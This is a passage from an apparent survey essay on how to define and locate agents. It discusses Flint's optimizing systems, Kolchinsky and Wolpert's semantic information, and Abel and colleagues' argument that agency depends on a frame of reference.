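The methods so far require someone to list the variables or specify the inputs and outputs. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) begins with a closed physical system that includes both whatever does the optimising and whatever it optimises. Flint calls the system an *optimizing system* if it tends to move from a wide range of configurations, the *basin of attraction*, to a much smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way.

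Flint imagines sealing a team of builders in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone removes a few walls at night, the builders replace them the next day, and the chamber still ends up containing the house in the blueprint. Balls bouncing around a billiard table have no such tendency, because moving one changes where they all come to rest.

A program that calculates the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving an estimate is another example, since it recovers if someone overwrites the estimate while it is running. Flint says that any starting number will work, but in the code he gives, a starting value of −1 leads to −√2, and from 100 the estimate grows without limit. This doesn't count against the definition, because he accepts that every basin has an edge.

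Three bits that follow the majority rule also form an optimizing system, because all eight of their joint states lead to either all 0s or all 1s. The redundancy that several earlier measures penalised makes the trio qualify here. The self-copying and swapping pairs don't qualify, because no two of a pair's four states lead to the same state, so the possibilities never narrow.

The soap bubble qualifies too, as does a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, so being an optimizing system doesn't make something an agent. Flint agrees, and says a tree is an optimizing system but not a goal-directed agent. He suggests comparing such systems by how large and varied a disturbance they can overcome. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over a barrier that would stop it from rolling. He also asks how easily a tiny change could give the system a new target. Changing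 a few memory registers is enough to make a robot put a vase somewhere else, but changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require editing the genes in all its cells.

Flint's idea of *duality* bears most directly on where an agent is. Duality is the extent to which we can separate the part of a system that optimises from the part it optimises. This is easy for the robot and the vase but makes no sense for the tree. We can therefore look for a boundary between an agent and its world, but some systems won't have one. Flint doesn't give a formula for duality, but he observes that systems like the robot and vase often recover when someone moves the vase and fail after slight damage to the robot. We might then look for the agent wherever small disturbances do the most harm, though this would also include the robot's power cable. Kenton and colleagues point out that Flint's definition doesn't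 specify which part is the agent. They doubt that retargeting can identify it, because changing almost any variable changes the outcome.

Flint still needs someone to choose a closed system, a way of describing its configurations, and a set of target configurations.

### Information that keeps a system going

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, use survival as the goal. If a scientist gives a system a goal, they argue, then information that serves the goal has meaning for the scientist, not for the system. Nobody has to assign an organism the goal of staying alive. They define *semantic information* as the information about its environment that a system needs in order to keep existing, and measure it in three steps:

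1. Start with the usual correlations between many systems and their environments, let time pass, and measure the systems' *viability*. This is the negative of the entropy of their states, so it is high if they stay within a narrow range. Dead animals decay into a vast number of different states, which lowers viability.
2. Start again with the correlations scrambled, for example by moving each system to another's environment. The resulting loss of viability is the value of the information.
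3. Try milder ways of scrambling, and find the one that keeps the least information without any loss of viability. The information it keeps is the semantic information.

Rocks moved to different fields crumble no faster over the following year. Hurricanes moved to other places with warm water and cold air do about as well an hour later. But birds that remember where they hid food are more likely to die if someone moves them to random places in the forest. The method therefore separates organisms from hurricanes, which Ramstead said a definition of living individuals must do. The value can also be negative, as for a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it.

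Only some of what a bird knows is semantic information. Suppose its food is in one of two trees, and it remembers which tree has the food and which of two colours a nearby stone is. Its memory then has 2 bits of information about the forest. Scrambling the bit about the stone does the bird no harm, so only the bit about the food is semantic.

These results depend on how we divide the world into system and environment, on the timescale and on the starting distribution. Over an hour, for example, the bird hardly needs its memory. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing all three to maximise semantic information, which might let us find agents automatically. Unlike maximising self-prediction, this doesn't always favour the set of everything, because a system that includes everything has no environment to have information about, so its semantic information is 0. But two birds in separate forests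 together have twice as much semantic information as one bird, so maximising the total would still merge them into one agent. We could instead maximise the share of a system's information that is semantic, but if the birds have equal shares, the pair would score the same as each bird alone.

Another difficulty is that organisms don't always act to preserve themselves. A honeybee that stings a bear usually dies, so its information about the bear lowers its own viability. The same information helps the colony survive, which is a reason to consider the colony the agent. It is harder to find a suitable larger system for a Pacific salmon that uses smell to find the stream where it will spawn and die.

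### Is agency relative to a frame of reference?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that choices like these are unavoidable. They start from an account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to that goal. They argue that each of these four properties depends on a prior commitment, and they call the commitments together a *reference frame*.

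They illustrate the boundary with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. A stick in someone's hand may belong to the person or to the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. They base their case for the source of action on Kenton and colleagues, who show that which variables count as decisions depends on which ones the model includes. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, and someone builds it. If the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and whether its readings are correct, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out the readings instead makes it the goal.

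Goals are no easier to establish. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a goal that makes every outcome equally good fits any behaviour. Whether something adapts depends on which changes count as adaptation. A working thermostat reacts to the temperature, but its rule for reacting never changes.

Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a proof to future work. Some of their claims are also weaker than their conclusion. For example, they claim only that two plausible sets of variables give different answers about the source of action in some cases, which doesn't show that the answer varies for every system.

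The best reply is that agency can be relative without being arbitrary. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it from the train or the platform, but a rule converts one speed into the other, and whether the train collides with something doesn't depend on the frame. The three models in the thermometer example label the same variables differently, but they don't contradict one another about what would have changed if the designer had wanted a different scale. And if a rock fell into a pipe by chance, it won't adapt to a wider pipe, whichever variables we select. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but it isn't if some frames are better than others. They themselves ask which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and suggest predictive power as a candidate.

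This reply works only if people can agree on what makes a frame better, and they do not yet agree on what an agent is. Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat is not an agent, while Orseau and colleagues treat it as a borderline case. It would have almost no semantic information by Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, since it lasts about as long whether or not it registers the right temperature. These researchers could disagree about the thermostat even if they all drew its boundary in the same place.
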